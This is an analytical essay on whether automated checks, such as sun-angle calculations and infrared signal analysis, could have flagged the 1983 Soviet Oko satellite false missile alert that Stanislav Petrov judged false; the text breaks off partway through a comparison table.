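# Whether machine anomaly detection could have flagged the 1983 Oko false alert

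## The 1983 alert and the system that raised it

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko (Russian for "eye"), a Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, reported that the United States had fired an intercontinental ballistic missile at the Soviet Union. Within minutes it reported four more launches. The Soviet military had formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and the duty officer at Oko's command centre, correctly judged the alert false. The story reached the press after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Petrov later received several international awards.

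An automatic check might also have flagged the alert as false, using several clues. The sun was at an awkward angle for the satellite, the infrared signal came from something other than a rocket, no other sensor had confirmed a launch, and five missiles would have been an oddly small first strike. But the check might instead have repeated Oko's mistake, and the duty officer might have believed it if officers trusted it more than they trusted Oko.

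Hindsight makes the question look easier than it is. Anyone who knows that sunlight fooled the system can write a rule to ignore sunlight. A check therefore counts as a success here only if it meets three conditions:

1. Engineers could have specified it before that night, from what they knew or could have measured by then.
2. It would have worked in the minutes available.
3. It would not also have dismissed a real attack.

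The second condition leaves little time. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the warning time from Soviet ground radars at 15 minutes at most, which the Soviets hoped to extend to perhaps 30 with satellites. Petrov eventually got a conclusive answer by waiting. In the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled realising after 23 minutes that nothing had happened. Waiting was a perfectly accurate check, but it took far too long. The third condition rules out a program that labels every alert false, which would have been right on 26 September and on every other night of the Cold War but useless for detecting a real attack.

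### From the telescope to the telephone

The system's hardware is better documented than the events of that night, which are known mostly from Petrov's interviews, a general's memoir and a few semi-official Russian histories. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents virtually nonexistent.

Oko's satellites flew on elongated twelve-hour orbits. Forden and colleagues describe a path that climbed from about 1,200 km above the Earth to roughly 32,000 km over northern Europe, where each satellite had a grazing view of the missile fields in the continental United States. The satellites took turns watching the fields. On the night of the alert, Cosmos 1382 was on watch and just reaching the top of its orbit.

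Accounts disagree on how many satellites were working. Forden and colleagues give nine, but Podvig, who co-wrote that article, now gives seven. Seven looks right. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) includes a table of launches, which lists seven satellites in these orbits whose estimated working lives include 26 September 1983. Cosmos 1456, launched that April, had stopped working in August, and Cosmos 1481 had failed to reach its working orbit in July. The higher figure probably came from the size of the full constellation, which was nine.

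Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor to detect the hot exhaust plume of a rocket engine against the black background of space. It also carried several smaller telescopes, which according to Podvig most likely gave a wide-angle view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. Operators used that view as an auxiliary channel, so they could look at a picture as well as the computer's output.

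The designers put almost all the processing on the ground. The satellite sent its images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km southwest of Moscow. American warning satellites instead removed most of the natural infrared background on board and sent down only about half of one percent of what they collected. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Soviet design transmitted data at about fifteen times the American rate. Because the raw signal was already at Serpukhov-15, a second program could have checked it without any change to the satellite, though the station's computers may not have had capacity to spare in 1983.

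At Serpukhov-15, a computer algorithm processed the data and classed the signal as a missile launch. A siren went off, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov told the BBC that the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and that the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's book on AI and security, describes one launch, then two, then two more. The difference is small, but it means there is no agreed timeline for reconstructing the data a program would have received minute by minute.

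By Podvig's account, the alarm went automatically, without input from Petrov, to the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, and apparently up the whole chain to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had thought this possible in 2000, because Petrov's recollections suggested that the General Staff was telephoning him for more information.

The crew then tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They also checked the visual picture, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the army command centre that he judged the alarm to be false.

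That is the best reading of a confused record. Forden and colleagues write that Petrov "took no action". The BBC article contradicts itself, saying first that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors and later that he called the duty officer at army headquarters to report a system malfunction. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical piece from a Russian security think tank, quotes him telling the news agency TASS that he called his command two minutes later to say that the computer had failed. These accounts are consistent if "did not report" means that he did not report an attack. The system forwarded the alarm automatically, so it would have left the bunker even if he had stayed silent. His call added a human opinion that the automatic message was wrong.

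It is also unclear whether Petrov was supposed to judge the alert himself. Forden and colleagues describe his centre as responsible for validating the satellites' warnings before passing them on. According to the PIR Center, the duty officer's job was to report the signal, not analyse it, and the main warning centre above him would compare it with other sensors. Petrov's own description to the BBC is closer to the PIR Center's account, since he remembered a protocol that based the decision on the computer readouts.

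### What the computer had already decided

By the time Petrov picked up the telephone, a computer had already made the assessment he faced, and had got it wrong. The satellites' developers intended computers, rather than people, to make this assessment, and took particular pride in that. A machine that might have caught the error would therefore have been a second one, checking the first.

Oko's algorithm was a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category. It took in infrared data from Cosmos 1382 and classified it as a launch. A classifier like this can make two kinds of error. One is a false alert, a warning of an attack that is not happening, such as the five launches reported on 26 September. The other is a miss, a real attack that the system fails to report or dismisses. It would have been a miss if five real missiles had risen from Montana that night and Petrov had made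 the same telephone call. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If engineers raise the brightness at which a signal counts as a launch, fewer reflections will set off the siren, but some rockets may not set it off either.

Anomaly detection automatically flags data that depart from a learned or specified pattern, without necessarily identifying what the data are. At Serpukhov-15, an anomaly detector might have added a caution to the "launch" alert because the signal did not resemble those recorded from earlier rocket launches, but someone would still have had to decide how to respond.

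Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one assessment. The crew did a rough version of this by hand when they compared the infrared alarm with a visual picture in which they could see no missile.

Soviet engineers at some point provided for doubtful data. Photographs published in 2012 from a second command centre, near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East, show an operator's terminal with indicators for "single target", "group of targets" and "massive launch", and separate ones for "interference" and "false alarm". Construction of that centre began in 1981 but trials started only in 1991, so the terminal is poor evidence of what equipment Petrov had in 1983.

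### The "highest" rating and the thirty checks

The system attached a reliability rating to the alert, which Petrov told the BBC was "highest". The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review of the journalist's history of the late Cold War arms race, gives the rating as "High Reliability", and Imbrie and Buchanan write that the computer reported its highest level of confidence. These sources don't amount to three separate confirmations, because Hoffman interviewed Petrov and the other versions probably go back to him as well. There is no particular reason to doubt Petrov on this point, but no Soviet printout or manual has surfaced to support him.

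It is also unclear what the grade measured. It could have been an estimate of the chance that a missile was in flight, or it could have meant only that the signal had passed the program's own tests. In the second case, a very bright reflection could receive the highest grade without being any stronger evidence of an attack.

Petrov's memory of those tests needs careful reading because he described them differently in two interviews. In the BBC interview he spoke of "28 or 29 security levels", a series of computer checks that a target had to pass after the system identified it. But The Register (2013), a technology news site, quotes a 2004 interview with *Moscow News* in which he said that the crew tested the equipment, checking the operation of all systems "on 30 levels, one after another", while reports came in that everything was correct.

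Both accounts could be true, or one memory may have turned into the other over nine years. Podvig also describes the crew testing the hardware and software and finding nothing wrong, which supports the account of an equipment check. The claim that the signal itself cleared nearly thirty automatic filters depends on one interview, given three decades after the event. It is plausible, since a warning system would be unlikely to sound a siren on a single raw reading, but it remains unverified.

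Even if the number of checkpoints is accurate, it is less reassuring than it sounds. If all the checkpoints used data from one satellite looking from one angle, they would share any flaw in that data. Passing them would show that the signal was strong and consistent, but a reflection could also produce such a signal.

### Why Petrov doubted it

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, and they do not all come from the same interview:

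- A surprise attack out of nowhere seemed unlikely to him, even in a very tense autumn.
- An American first strike would not consist of a handful of missiles. Forden and colleagues summarise his view as "nobody starts a war with just five missiles."
- Oko was new, false alerts were known to happen, and its reliability was still in question.
- Operators watching by other means told him that they had registered no missiles.
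- The alert was suspiciously strong and clear. He was not sure that a target could pass every checkpoint under those circumstances.

The fourth reason has the weakest support in the record. The BBC calls these people "satellite radar operators" and describes them as a support service whose information did not count under the protocol. They may well have been the crew members at the visual monitors. The PIR Center points out that Petrov's account of this changed between interviews. In some he said that he was forbidden to use what the monitor operators told him, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped him decide. Both statements could be true, since he could have been influenced by evidence he was supposed to disregard, but the change makes it hard to know how much the visual check mattered to him at the time.

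The third reason is well supported. Podvig's 2002 history describes a programme plagued by spacecraft malfunctions and software problems. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a self-destruct package that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and by 1983 the Soviets had lost 11 out of 31 satellites that way. Self-destruction is a different fault from reporting missiles that don't exist, but an officer who knew this history had good grounds to doubt the system's alerts.

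Petrov reached the right conclusion without knowing that reflected sunlight had caused the alert. He relied on the pattern of the supposed attack, the equipment's record and the lack of confirmation. An automatic check could in principle have done the same without a theory of reflections, but it would have needed some of the knowledge that Petrov brought to the bunker, most of which was not in the satellite's data.

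Petrov was much less certain than the legend suggests. He told the BBC that he thought the odds were 50-50 and was never absolutely sure. He also believed the outcome depended on who was on shift. By his account, he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and the others were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. He thought any of them would have reported the alarm as real.

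### What the investigators found

The Soviet military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. Its report is known only second-hand, chiefly through a 1993 memoir by Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence units of the Air Defence Forces. According to Podvig, who cites that memoir, the commission reportedly found that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. In his 2002 history, he similarly writes that the software could not cope properly with reflections of the sun.

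Forden and colleagues are more specific. They guess that high clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight into the sensor. This agrees with what the commission reportedly found, but it is a separate reconstruction by outside physicists, based on orbits and dates. The commission's reported finding is vaguer but more useful here because it places the fault in the software. On that account, the satellite did measure bright infrared light, and a program then misidentified it.

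Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. He received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general whom the PIR Center consulted, was less critical of the equipment. He said that the satellite layer was still in pilot operation, and that the duty officers had no experience of the new complex and could not have expected such an effect.

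N. G. Zavaliy's *Rubezhi oborony* (2003), a Russian history of the country's missile and space defences, dates the episode to July 1983 and mentions a stern conversation between the minister of defence and the system's chief designer. The date is probably a mistake, since Petrov and the other accounts agree on 26 September. But false alerts were common, so there could have been a separate one in July.

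### The levels above Petrov, and how close it came

Petrov could not have launched anything. He was at Serpukhov-15, the command post of one division, which was several levels of command below any decision to launch. The table follows Podvig's description.

| Level | Its part in the procedure | What happened on 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Serpukhov-15 | Ran the satellites and processed their data | The algorithm raised the alarm; Petrov reported it as false |
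| Command post of the early-warning army | Assessed warnings and forwarded them | Received the automatic alarm, then Petrov's assessment |
| Main command centre of the Air Defence Forces | Passed warnings to the General Staff | Apparently passed on both |
| Central Command Post of the General Staff | Could start the nuclear command sequence | Apparently received both; no evidence that it considered acting |
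| Political and military leadership | Could authorise the first step towards a launch | No evidence of any such authorisation |

There is real dispute about what the top two levels would have done with a confirmed warning. Blair (2014), an American specialist in nuclear command and control, held that the Soviets had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles on sensor reports alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. He called the policy "accident-prone". He also described the Soviet system of 1983 as primed to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly, and he considered this alert the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. On this view, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the leadership would probably have had minutes to decide, under strong pressure to fire.

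Moscow was fearful enough in 1983 to make the alert believable. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo were afraid, to varying degrees, of a Western first strike that year. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then headed the KGB and was the Soviet leader by 1983, had told the agency that its main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

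Podvig argues that the September 1983 alert, even if believed, could have led at most to what he calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue the preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later order but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of an attack, which it expected to come as nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decide not to. They might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not responded.

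Geography explains much of this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars near the United States, so its radars could detect incoming warheads only late in their flight. Satellites could raise an alert sooner, but the leadership would still have had little time to confirm it and decide. In the late 1960s or early 1970s, a planning commission had recommended that the country rely on missiles that could survive an attack and be fired afterwards. In the early 1980s the military began moving towards a plan to launch during an attack, but the order would still come after the first explosions.

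Not all specialists have described Soviet policy this way. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, counts launch on warning among the three types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced. Podvig (1994) once called it a significant part of both countries' strategies. His later position draws on Valery Yarynich's 2003 book on nuclear command and on conversations with Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. These sources are few but well placed, and they describe the command system in far more detail than arguments that the Soviets relied on launch on warning usually do. Podvig concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, but he argues that the Soviets considered relying on this option and decided against it.

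Podvig also thinks that the higher centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. Hendrickx similarly says in *EKS*, a study of Russia's newer warning satellites, that commanders higher up could well have called off the alert when ground radars did not confirm it. Lata goes further and says that the satellites were not yet part of the control loop. That is hard to reconcile with Oko's formal acceptance in December 1982 and with the automatic forwarding that Podvig describes. The claim also comes from correspondence nearly four decades later, in an article written to deflate Petrov's reputation.

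The record of other errors supports Podvig's view. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack went out as a real alarm to every higher centre, including the General Staff. In March 1979 a trajectory used for calibration entered the system as a real American missile. Neither the 1978 nor the 1979 alarm triggered the retaliatory procedure.

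If the system behaved that way, an automatic check in 1983 would have been less valuable than the popular story implies, because several other people were in a position to correct the error. But the army command centre called off the 1978 alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and in 1983 Petrov's assessment followed the alarm up the chain of command, so neither case shows what the General Staff would have done with a warning that everyone below had endorsed.

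## What the sun's position could have revealed

Engineers could have calculated the sun's position relative to any satellite and missile field years before the alert, without sensor data. The commission reportedly found that Oko's software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, so a lighting check is an obvious candidate for flagging the false alert. Whether it would have worked depends on how sunlight reached the satellite, and the usual account of that has a problem.

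### Why Oko watched the Earth's edge

A satellite looking straight down at a missile field sees any rocket against sunlit ground and cloud. According to *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022), a set of lecture slides by one of Forden and Podvig's co-authors, a sensor needs a line of perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 detectors to find a missile against that background. Each detector must cover a patch of the Earth so small that the sunlight from it doesn't drown out the missile.

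Oko's designers avoided the difficulty by looking sideways. Seen from the satellite, the American missile fields lay close to the edge of the Earth's disc, and a rocket would climb above that edge until it had only black space behind it. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, works out how low the satellite had to sit in the missile's sky for this to happen. Picture the line of sight running from the satellite to the point where the rocket's engine burns out, and then continuing past it. The line dips towards the Earth before heading out into space. If it clears the cloud tops at its lowest point, the background is black. The highest permissible angle *a* between the satellite and the horizontal, measured at the burnout point, is given by

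cos *a* = (Earth's radius + height of clouds) / (Earth's radius + height of burnout)

With an Earth radius of 6,378 km, clouds at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, *a* is about 14 degrees. Podvig's paper gives a range of 12 to 15 degrees. In his 2002 history, he uses 12 degrees and calculates that each satellite was low enough to watch the fields for about six hours a day.

Podvig thinks that poor Soviet sensors, often given as the reason for this geometry, only partly explain it. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, would have been out of sight of any Soviet ground station if placed to look down on the United States. It would also have cost more to launch, which mattered when satellites lasted about two years.

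Oko's choice of wavelength gave it a second protection against sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that a filter passed only a narrow band of infrared, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, both main products of burning American rocket fuel, glow strongly at 2.7 micrometres, and hot carbon dioxide also does at 4.3. The atmosphere contains the same gases, but they are cold and mostly absorb light at these wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud crosses this air on the way down and again on the way up, and at a grazing angle the second crossing is very long. A plume therefore appears bright to the sensor against a dark Earth.

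The same air also hides the missile at first. Forden and colleagues estimate that a plume becomes visible at an altitude of 10 to 15 km in the 2.7 µm band and 30 to 40 km in the 4.3 µm band. The designers gave up detecting a missile during roughly its first minute of flight in return for fewer false alerts, so they had considered reflected sunlight from the start.

### How a cloud could look like a rocket

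High cloud can defeat both protections. It lies above most of the absorbing air, so sunlight can reflect off it to the satellite without losing much strength. If the cloud is also at the edge of Earth's disc, it appears where the sensor is designed to detect rising missiles.

At 4.3 micrometres, the air hides a missile until it reaches 30 km, so it would also hide a cloud at 10 km. At 2.7 micrometres, a missile becomes visible at 10 to 15 km, which is about as high as clouds over Montana usually get. The cloud explanation therefore fits the shorter wavelength much better, unless Oko's filter was wide enough to admit light from outside the absorption band. Forden and colleagues leave open which band the satellites used.

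A cloud's brightness also depends on how it reflects sunlight. Clouds normally reflect diffusely, scattering light in all directions, so only a little goes towards any one observer. Specular reflection, like that from a mirror, sends light mostly in one direction. Because the sun's disc is only about half a degree across, a perfect mirror returns its light in an equally narrow beam, and an observer in that beam sees something about 46,000 times brighter than a perfectly white diffuse surface. No cloud is a perfect mirror, but some high clouds contain flat ice crystals. If such crystals lined up over one ten-thousandth of a cloud's area, they could send an observer in the beam several times more light than the rest of the cloud.

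Forden and colleagues base their explanation on this effect, attributing the false alert to sunlit high clouds above Malmstrom. They suppose that the sun, the missile field and Cosmos 1382 lined up close to the autumn equinox, so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Different clouds would have caught the light in turn, which would explain why the launches appeared one after another. By their account, a line from the satellite to Malmstrom, continued into space, would have met the sun at the moment the siren sounded.

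They acknowledge that much of this is inference, calling it "the guess now" and later "speculations", and adding the condition "if there were indeed high clouds". Their article cites no weather record for Montana. In support, they mention that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite at a different viewing angle the following year. This suggests that reflections were the problem but doesn't show that the reflections were mirror-like or came from Malmstrom.

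### Testing the alignment

Anyone can check part of this with a date, a time and a map. The calculation below is independent of Forden and colleagues' work and uses rounded figures, but the resulting mismatch is much too large to be a rounding error.

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the alert shortly after midnight Moscow time. The Soviet Union was still on summer time, four hours ahead of UTC, so if the alert came at 00:15 on 26 September, it was 20:15 UTC on 25 September. It was early afternoon in Montana, and the sun had reached its highest point of the day at Malmstrom about 58 minutes earlier.

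The sun's height *h* above the horizon can be calculated from the latitude *L*, the sun's declination *d* (its angle north or south of the equator) and the hour angle *H* (how far the sun has moved since crossing the meridian, at 15 degrees an hour).

sin *h* = sin *L* sin *d* + cos *L* cos *d* cos *H*

Malmstrom is at 47.5 degrees north. Two days after the equinox, the sun was 0.9 degrees south of the equator, and the Earth turns 14.5 degrees in 58 minutes. These values give sin *h* = 0.64, so the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon.

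At 40 degrees above Malmstrom's horizon, the sun was far too high to line up with the base and a satellite low in the sky there. That alignment would have required the sun to be on the horizon, and it did not set at Malmstrom until after 5 a.m. Moscow time. A horizontal mirror needs less perfect alignment because it reflects light upward at the same angle at which it arrives. But it would have reflected this sunlight at 40 degrees, and an Oko satellite was in a position to detect missiles only when it was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon.

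Other assumptions about the time and place help very little, apart from one that contradicts the record:

| Place and time assumed | Sun's height above the horizon |
|---|---|
| Malmstrom at 00:15, Moscow four hours ahead of UTC | 40° |
| Malmstrom at 00:15, Moscow three hours ahead of UTC | 35° |
| Grand Forks, North Dakota, at 00:15, Moscow four hours ahead | 35° |
| Malmstrom at midnight UTC, which was 4 a.m. in Moscow | 12° |

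The last row is suspiciously close to what the theory requires. Perhaps the reconstruction contains a time zone error, but there is no direct evidence of that, and the accounts of the night agree that the alert came just after midnight in Moscow.

Attributing the alert to another missile field does not help either, because the sun was at least as high over the others as over Grand Forks. Podvig places the top of a typical Oko orbit above a point in Tunisia, at 35 degrees north and 10 degrees east. Flat mirrors would have reflected the sun to a satellite there from a point off the coast of New England, about 3,500 km from Malmstrom. That point was also roughly 0.6 degrees inside the edge of the Earth's disc as seen from the satellite, while Podvig estimates that the sensor needed to cover a strip only 0.1 degrees wide along that edge.

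Ice crystals over Malmstrom could in principle have reflected sunlight to the satellite if they were tilted. They would have had to tilt at least 14 degrees from the horizontal, and nearer 30 given the compass directions of the sun and the satellite. Such large tilts are unlikely because flat crystals tend to fall with their broad faces close to level.

Ordinary scattering is a more promising explanation. Seen from Malmstrom, the sun was to the south-south-west and the satellite to the north-east, so the satellite viewed any cloud there lit largely from behind. Sunlight would have reached the sensor after scattering through about 50 degrees, and clouds scatter more light forwards than backwards. This would produce a bright cloud without mirror-like reflection, though probably not the enormous increase that Forden and colleagues describe. Software designed for a dark Earth might still have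 misclassified it.

Reflected sunlight remains the best explanation, partly because the commission reportedly reached the same conclusion. But it is doubtful that clouds above Malmstrom reflected the light, unless the alert happened several hours later than everyone remembers. That uncertainty matters for the design of a check.

### A check built on the sun's angle

The program would have been short. For each alert, it would calculate the directions from the suspected launch site to the satellite, to the sun and straight up. Orbital tables give the satellite's position, which Serpukhov-15 already needed to control the satellite, and an almanac gives the sun's. The program would then work out the direction in which a level mirror there would reflect sunlight, and calculate the angle between that direction and the direction to the satellite.

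Let **s**, **v** and **n** be unit vectors pointing to the sun, the satellite and the zenith. The mirrored ray is **m** = 2(**s**·**n**)**n** − **s**, and its angle to the satellite is arccos(**m**·**v**). If that angle is smaller than a chosen limit, the lighting is suspect.

This check needs no machine learning and little computing power. The station could have printed the results as a timetable, which staff could easily have consulted in the minutes available.

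The limit would have been hard to choose. An engineer worried about mirror-like glints might have set it at 5 degrees, or 10 to allow for wobbling crystals. On the figures above, the satellite was about 40 degrees from the mirrored ray. With either limit, the program would have reported that the lighting was fine, and Petrov would have had one more piece of machine output indicating that the missiles were real.

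A designer could use a broader test that measures how far sunlight has to turn at the cloud to reach the satellite, and flags any alert where the turn is below a set limit. To catch this alert, the limit would have to be a little over 50 degrees. But in late September, with a satellite near the top of its orbit, sunlight over Malmstrom stays within that limit from early afternoon until sunset, so the test would flag any alert there for about five hours a day.

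A flag that is up for five hours a day provides little information about any particular alert. It means only that a reflection is possible, which is also true on most afternoons when nothing goes wrong. How far it should shift the officer's judgement depends on how often reflections set off the siren. Recognising the reflection itself, perhaps with a program trained on examples, would also require the infrared data.

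### What the program should do with a bad angle

If the program found a suspicious angle, it could suppress the alert, require a brighter signal before sounding the siren, or let the siren sound as usual and add a note for the officer.

Suppression would have prevented the false alert if the limit was wide enough. It would also have kept the satellite from reporting real launches at predictable times, which the United States could have calculated as easily as the Soviet Union. Oko's orbits were not secret, and Podvig later used American tracking data to tell from small orbital changes when individual satellites had stopped working. An American planner who knew or suspected the rule would have needed only an almanac to find the hours when a launch would go unreported. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a five-hour gap would be ample for a surprise attack. Suppression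 therefore fails the condition that a check must not also dismiss a real attack, and its misses would be especially dangerous because the enemy could plan an attack around them.

A narrower limit that covered only true mirror angles would leave a short blind period, which another satellite might cover. Podvig writes that the full constellation would have more than one satellite watching at any moment, partly to reduce the chance that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind all of them at once. The seven satellites in 1983 gave the fields that double coverage for most of the day. But a limit this narrow would not have caught the alert of 26 September.

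With a higher brightness threshold, strong plumes would still trigger the siren in the afternoon, but the system would detect some missiles later and might miss the faintest. How much this would have helped that night depends on how bright the clouds were. If the signal was as strong as Petrov remembered, a modest increase would not have prevented the false alert, and an increase large enough to prevent it would also have suppressed alerts for any missile dimmer than a sunlit cloud.

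Adding a note is the safest of these options. The siren still sounds, the alarm still goes up the chain of command, and the officer also reads that the sun is in a position to cause reflections. On its own, the note can't make the system miss a real attack. It would have given Petrov a physical reason, which he lacked, why a working satellite and software might report missiles that weren't there. The crew's equipment tests could not have supplied that reason, because nothing was broken.

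Attaching a note to every afternoon alert could also cause problems. Officers might stop reading the notes, or they might start assuming that afternoon alerts were false, which would bring back the predictable blind period through their habits instead of the software. A note would be harder to misuse if it gave the actual angle and how often earlier signals at similar angles had turned out to be reflections. In 1983 there was probably too little data to calculate that rate.

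### Could the designers have seen it coming?

Engineers clearly knew that reflected sunlight could fool an infrared sensor, since the grazing view and the wavelength they probably chose both guard against it. Direct sunlight was a separate hazard. Podvig calculates that around sunset at the missile fields, a satellite could be pointed almost directly at the sun, which limited the useful time of the one or two satellites at the top of their orbits at that hour. Anyone planning the watch therefore had to track the sun's position.

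The sun had also caused false alarms elsewhere in the Soviet warning system. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list published by the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, records that radio noise from a solar outburst led the Riga radar station to send out warning information in April 1980. Solar noise caused another warning, from the stations at Sevastopol and Balkhash, on 25 December 1982, the month in which Oko entered service. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures by automated systems, describes how a US early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile in 1960. Radio noise and radar echoes have little to do with infrared light from clouds, so an engineer could not have learned from these cases which angle to test, but they did show that a warning system should account for the sun and moon.

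But Oko's engineers may have thought they had already solved the problem of reflected sunlight. The whole purpose of looking at the Earth's edge was to weaken it, and Forden and colleagues call the increase that resulted instead an "unexpected effect". In his own article, Forden more cautiously writes that it is hard to know whether the effect was totally unexpected. He suggests that this may have been the first time the rare alignment had occurred since the system became operational the year before.

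That suggestion is hard to reconcile with how regularly the geometry repeats. Near the equinox the sun moves north or south by only about 0.4 degrees a day, and each satellite returns to the same place in the sky about four minutes earlier than the day before. The lighting on 24 and 25 September must therefore have been almost the same as on the 26th. The sun also follows nearly the same path across the sky in mid-March, when Oko had been in service for about three months. Any alignment that mattered should have occurred before. The rare factor was more likely the weather, perhaps the right kind of cloud in the right place while the sun was behind it.

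The engineers still had little experience with this view. According to Podvig, the satellites flew in a test arrangement about 30 degrees further west until early 1981. From there they could not see the operational missile bases and were most likely watching test launches from California. They moved to their working positions in February and March 1981, and the constellation did not reach seven satellites until the middle of 1982. At best, the engineers had two earlier autumns of data on sunlit clouds near the missile fields, and only a handful of satellites were collecting data in the first.

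Serpukhov-15 had a team whose job was to adjust the program that failed, and one of its officers, Petrov, was on duty at the time. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He worked shifts as duty officer partly to keep in touch with the system. If Oko was rushed into service, as Petrov believed and Russia Matters also says, that may explain why nobody had yet adjusted the software to account for the sun's position.

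A designer could reasonably have specified a broad warning about the lighting before September 1983, knowing only that clouds reflect sunlight, that the sensor detects infrared, and that the sun would regularly be on the far side of the missile fields. A designer would have been much less likely to choose the exact limit that separated the night of the false alert from an ordinary afternoon.

### What the Soviets changed afterwards

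The Soviet military modified the software after the alert. According to the AI Incident Database, programmers rewrote it to filter out reflections more effectively. Forden and colleagues report changes to both hardware and software. Neither source explains how the new filter worked. It may have used the sun's angle, the shape or movement of the signal, a higher threshold, or some combination of them. The rewrite suggests that Soviet engineers could build an automatic remedy, but they wrote it after studying a recorded example of the failure, which nobody had before the alert.

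Forden and colleagues say that by 2000 the Russians had gained more than 15 years' experience and "an enviable database of natural phenomena". Engineers could use a record of how the background changed with the hour and the season to set the limit for a sun-angle check, and to work out how many false alerts each limit prevented and how much coverage it lost.

Sunlight at the Earth's edge may still be a concern for Russia. Postol infers from the orbit of the country's newest warning satellites, which is elongated like Oko's, that they still rely on the grazing view. Russia launched four of these satellites between 2015 and 2020. The orbit alone is weak evidence, however. Podvig points out that the United States planned to use similar orbits for satellites that can look straight down, in order to cover the polar regions.

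## Telling a rocket plume from a reflection

The sun's position can show that a reflection is possible, but a program has to examine the infrared signal to tell whether a particular bright spot is one. The signals from rockets and clouds differ greatly, and Oko could have measured some of the differences. Brightness is the easiest to measure, but it is not enough on its own to tell them apart.

### What the sensor would have recorded

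The Minuteman, the main American land-based missile in 1983, burned its three solid-fuel stages for about three minutes. A rocket plume's brightness changes as the rocket climbs, and Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), a blog post by Forden about newer American warning satellites, explains why. In the lower atmosphere, unburnt fuel in the exhaust burns in the surrounding oxygen, and shock waves heat the gas further as it hits the air. The plume is brightest at about 20 km altitude. Between roughly 40 and 90 km it dims, in what the post calls a "trough", because there is little oxygen left to burn the fuel and the shock is weak. The shock weakens because the rocket is moving about as fast as its exhaust, so the gas comes out almost at rest relative to the air. Above the trough, the thin air compresses and reheats the exhaust, and the plume brightens again.

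A cloud has no such sequence. Its brightness depends on the positions of the sun and the satellite, and the sun takes about four minutes to cross one degree of sky. Ice crystals also wobble as they fall, which would spread a change in brightness over minutes, whereas a perfectly flat reflector could light up between two scans.

A detector on a satellite adds up all the light from the patch it covers. In Forden's example the patch is half a kilometre on each side, so the light of one plume is combined with sunlight from 250,000 square metres of cloud. The plume therefore stands out less than it would from 100 metres away, where a large rocket's plume outshines everything around it. Water vapour absorbs most of the sunlight, but sometimes enough gets through for a cloud to show up. A companion post on Arms Control Wonk (2008) identifies a bright patch in a real launch image as almost certainly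 a thunderhead, which can reach 23 km, above the absorbing air. The image adds together about 200 seconds of frames, and the cloud would have looked faint in any one of them. Low clouds can also show up if the sun, cloud and satellite nearly line up, according to another post on Arms Control Wonk (2008). A large rocket's plume is much stronger. Forden (2008) noted that the plume of a Delta space rocket looked almost as bright as the brightest clouds, although the clouds' light had built up over many frames and the plume's had not. Forden put the plume's signal at least several hundred times above the noise. A Minuteman is a smaller rocket, so its margin would probably be narrower. On 26 September, a reflection was evidently bright enough to register as a launch in Oko's software.

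Oko's sensor limits how many other differences it could measure, but nobody has published its full specifications. Forden and colleagues think that satellites of this type used a rotating mirror to sweep the view across a line of detectors every three or four seconds, covering 15 to 20 square degrees. They mention Russian reports of arrays with about 1,000 detectors. An array of that size spread over four degrees would divide the view into squares about 3 km across at the distance of Montana. Oko's array may have been coarser, so the last column of this table is partly guesswork.

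| Feature | Minuteman plume | Sunlit cloud | Could Oko have measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
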